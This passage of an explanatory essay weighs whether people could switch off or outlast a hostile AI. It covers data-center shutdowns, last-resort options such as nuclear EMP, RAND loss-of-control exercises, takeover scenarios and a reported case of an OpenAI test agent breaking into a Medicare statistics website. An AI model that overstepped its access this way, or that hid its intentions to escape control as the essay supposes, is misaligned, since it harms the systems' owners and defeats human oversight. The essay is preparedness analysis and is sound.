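Cotra asks Lee whether, if robots had bodies as good as ours and their production doubled every year, we should expect the trend to continue. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs become quite predictable once production takes off. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year. After ten doublings, annual production would be:

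10,000 × 2^10 = 10.24 million

Manufacturers already ship several times 10,000 a year, so they would need fewer doublings from here. But the calculation assumes a lot:

- The robots can do the work. Ten million robots that can dance but can't replace a pump wouldn't keep a data center running.
- They last. If each robot worked for two years, about 15 million would be working at the end. If each worked for only a week, there would be about 200,000.
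- Suppliers can provide about 1,000 times as many motors, batteries and other parts.
- Customers keep buying them, and governments keep allowing it.

Production would also have to grow unusually fast. Solar power is one of Cotra's examples of a clear trend, but annual solar installations worldwide took about 14 years, from 2010 to 2024, to double five times.

### Pulling the plug

People could also switch AI off deliberately, which would be easiest while most servers are in a few places.

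The data centers are conspicuous because they use so much electricity. If an H100 chip and its share of the cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, the equivalent of 16 million H100s uses about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Power companies know where such large customers are and can cut off their electricity.

But closing one data center wouldn't be enough. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several. Switching off a data center stops the copies running there, but it doesn't destroy every file from which someone could restart the model.

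Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that people might depend on the same AI systems they needed to switch off. Suppose hostile AI systems had a protected headquarters and help from copies elsewhere. People could shut down the copies they caught, but would then have trouble getting useful work out of their own servers and robots. He thinks this could let the AI systems at the headquarters overtake people in resources. People might also see those systems gathering money and equipment but be unable to tell how dangerous they were.

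This is a good argument that waiting too long would be costly, but it assumes that AI systems have already obtained a protected headquarters.

Switching AI off would do more harm as people came to rely on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and made hospitals postpone operations. If AI were equally widespread, shutting it down over a false alarm might cause as much disruption. An official would therefore want strong evidence first, and waiting for it would give a hostile system more time.

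### Last resorts

Some people have suggested more drastic ways to stop an AI system that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to try quickly and on its own.

The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

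150 million × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, the walls of a data center might protect the computers inside. The pulses could wreck the power grid and communications that people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might also think the United States was attacking them and launch their own missiles.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but perhaps no more effective. Governments have done it within a single country, as Egypt's did for five days in 2011, but the global internet has no central switch. It has over 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of it in time. A partial shutdown could slow a rogue AI system, but it would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. It wouldn't remove the AI system from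 computers it had already reached, and people would have to search for it without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue system. Some programs could spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs, while others could find and delete it. This would probably do less damage than nuclear explosions, but nobody knows whether it would work, and the new programs might get out of control too.

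Vermeer deliberately chose a very hard case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and may be able to survive without human maintainers. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against it, and that it's most important to prevent such a situation from arising. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, which he says are probably critical parts of any overall strategy. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to an AI system that still runs in a few known buildings and needs people to repair them.

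Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. In the costly cases, people can still contain the AI system and neutralize the threat. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing in advance to limit what an AI system could attack.

### Whether anyone has a plan

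Even a reliable off switch only helps if people know when to use it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide.

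The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, and some of those responses ruled out others. For example, a threat that might deter a government might have no effect on an AI agent. Many players thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond to such an attack. They wanted a plan for finding and shutting down affected systems, including robots, but said the government hadn't worked one out.

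The exercise is better evidence about governments than about AI. Its organizers decided in advance that the agents would spread everywhere, so we can't learn from it whether real agents could. But officials had no plan for this scenario, which is worrying even if we doubt it could happen.

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps at an earlier stage. It says that governments and companies don't agree on the best warning signs, and that no clear threshold exists for declaring an emergency. Detection mostly relies on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The report recommends regular drills and suggests that governments consider making companies report incidents. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains a lot of resources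 before anyone detects the problem.

### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia shows how long detection can take. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved researching public spending on medicine. The agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance program.

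Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
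| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The Australian government's systems hadn't detected the Medicare breach by an OpenAI agent, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company then took four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where the security team found it during a daily check.

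The agent did little damage. It read program files and unpublished statistics and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Such a small intrusion is much easier to miss than a blackout in Sydney, which people would notice at once, although they might not know that an AI agent had caused it.

The delay is still worrying because a hostile AI system would try to look harmless while it prepared. A group of unauthorized copies that doubled every two weeks would grow about 60-fold in 83 days. OpenAI could have stopped its agent immediately if it had noticed the breach, so it needed better monitoring of the agent rather than a better way to shut the agent down.

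### What dependence protects us from

Cotra points out that an AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But this deters only a system that cares about its future and understands what it needs. A system that mistakenly believed its robots could replace people, for example, might kill everyone and then stop working itself.

AI's dependence on people does much less to prevent serious harm. The agent that broke into Medicare's website was trying to answer a question, and nothing suggests that it considered the long-term need for people to maintain OpenAI's servers.

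AI systems that depend on people could still take over and keep them working. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that AI systems in control would be in no hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

That may underestimate how much power the workers would have. In March 1920, rebels supported by part of the German army seized Berlin and drove out the government. The rebels had most of the guns in the city, but millions of workers went on strike, and Berlin lost its electricity, gas and trains. Many civil servants refused to obey the rebels, and the coup collapsed within days.

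Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944 to hinder the German occupiers, with much worse results. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western cities. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter.

The rebels in Berlin failed partly because they had nobody to replace the strikers, while the Germans in the Netherlands could still run the trains they needed. An AI system with few robots would also be unable to replace strikers. With enough robots to keep its data centers running, it could wait out a strike even if it couldn't run the rest of the economy, because the strikers would go hungry first.
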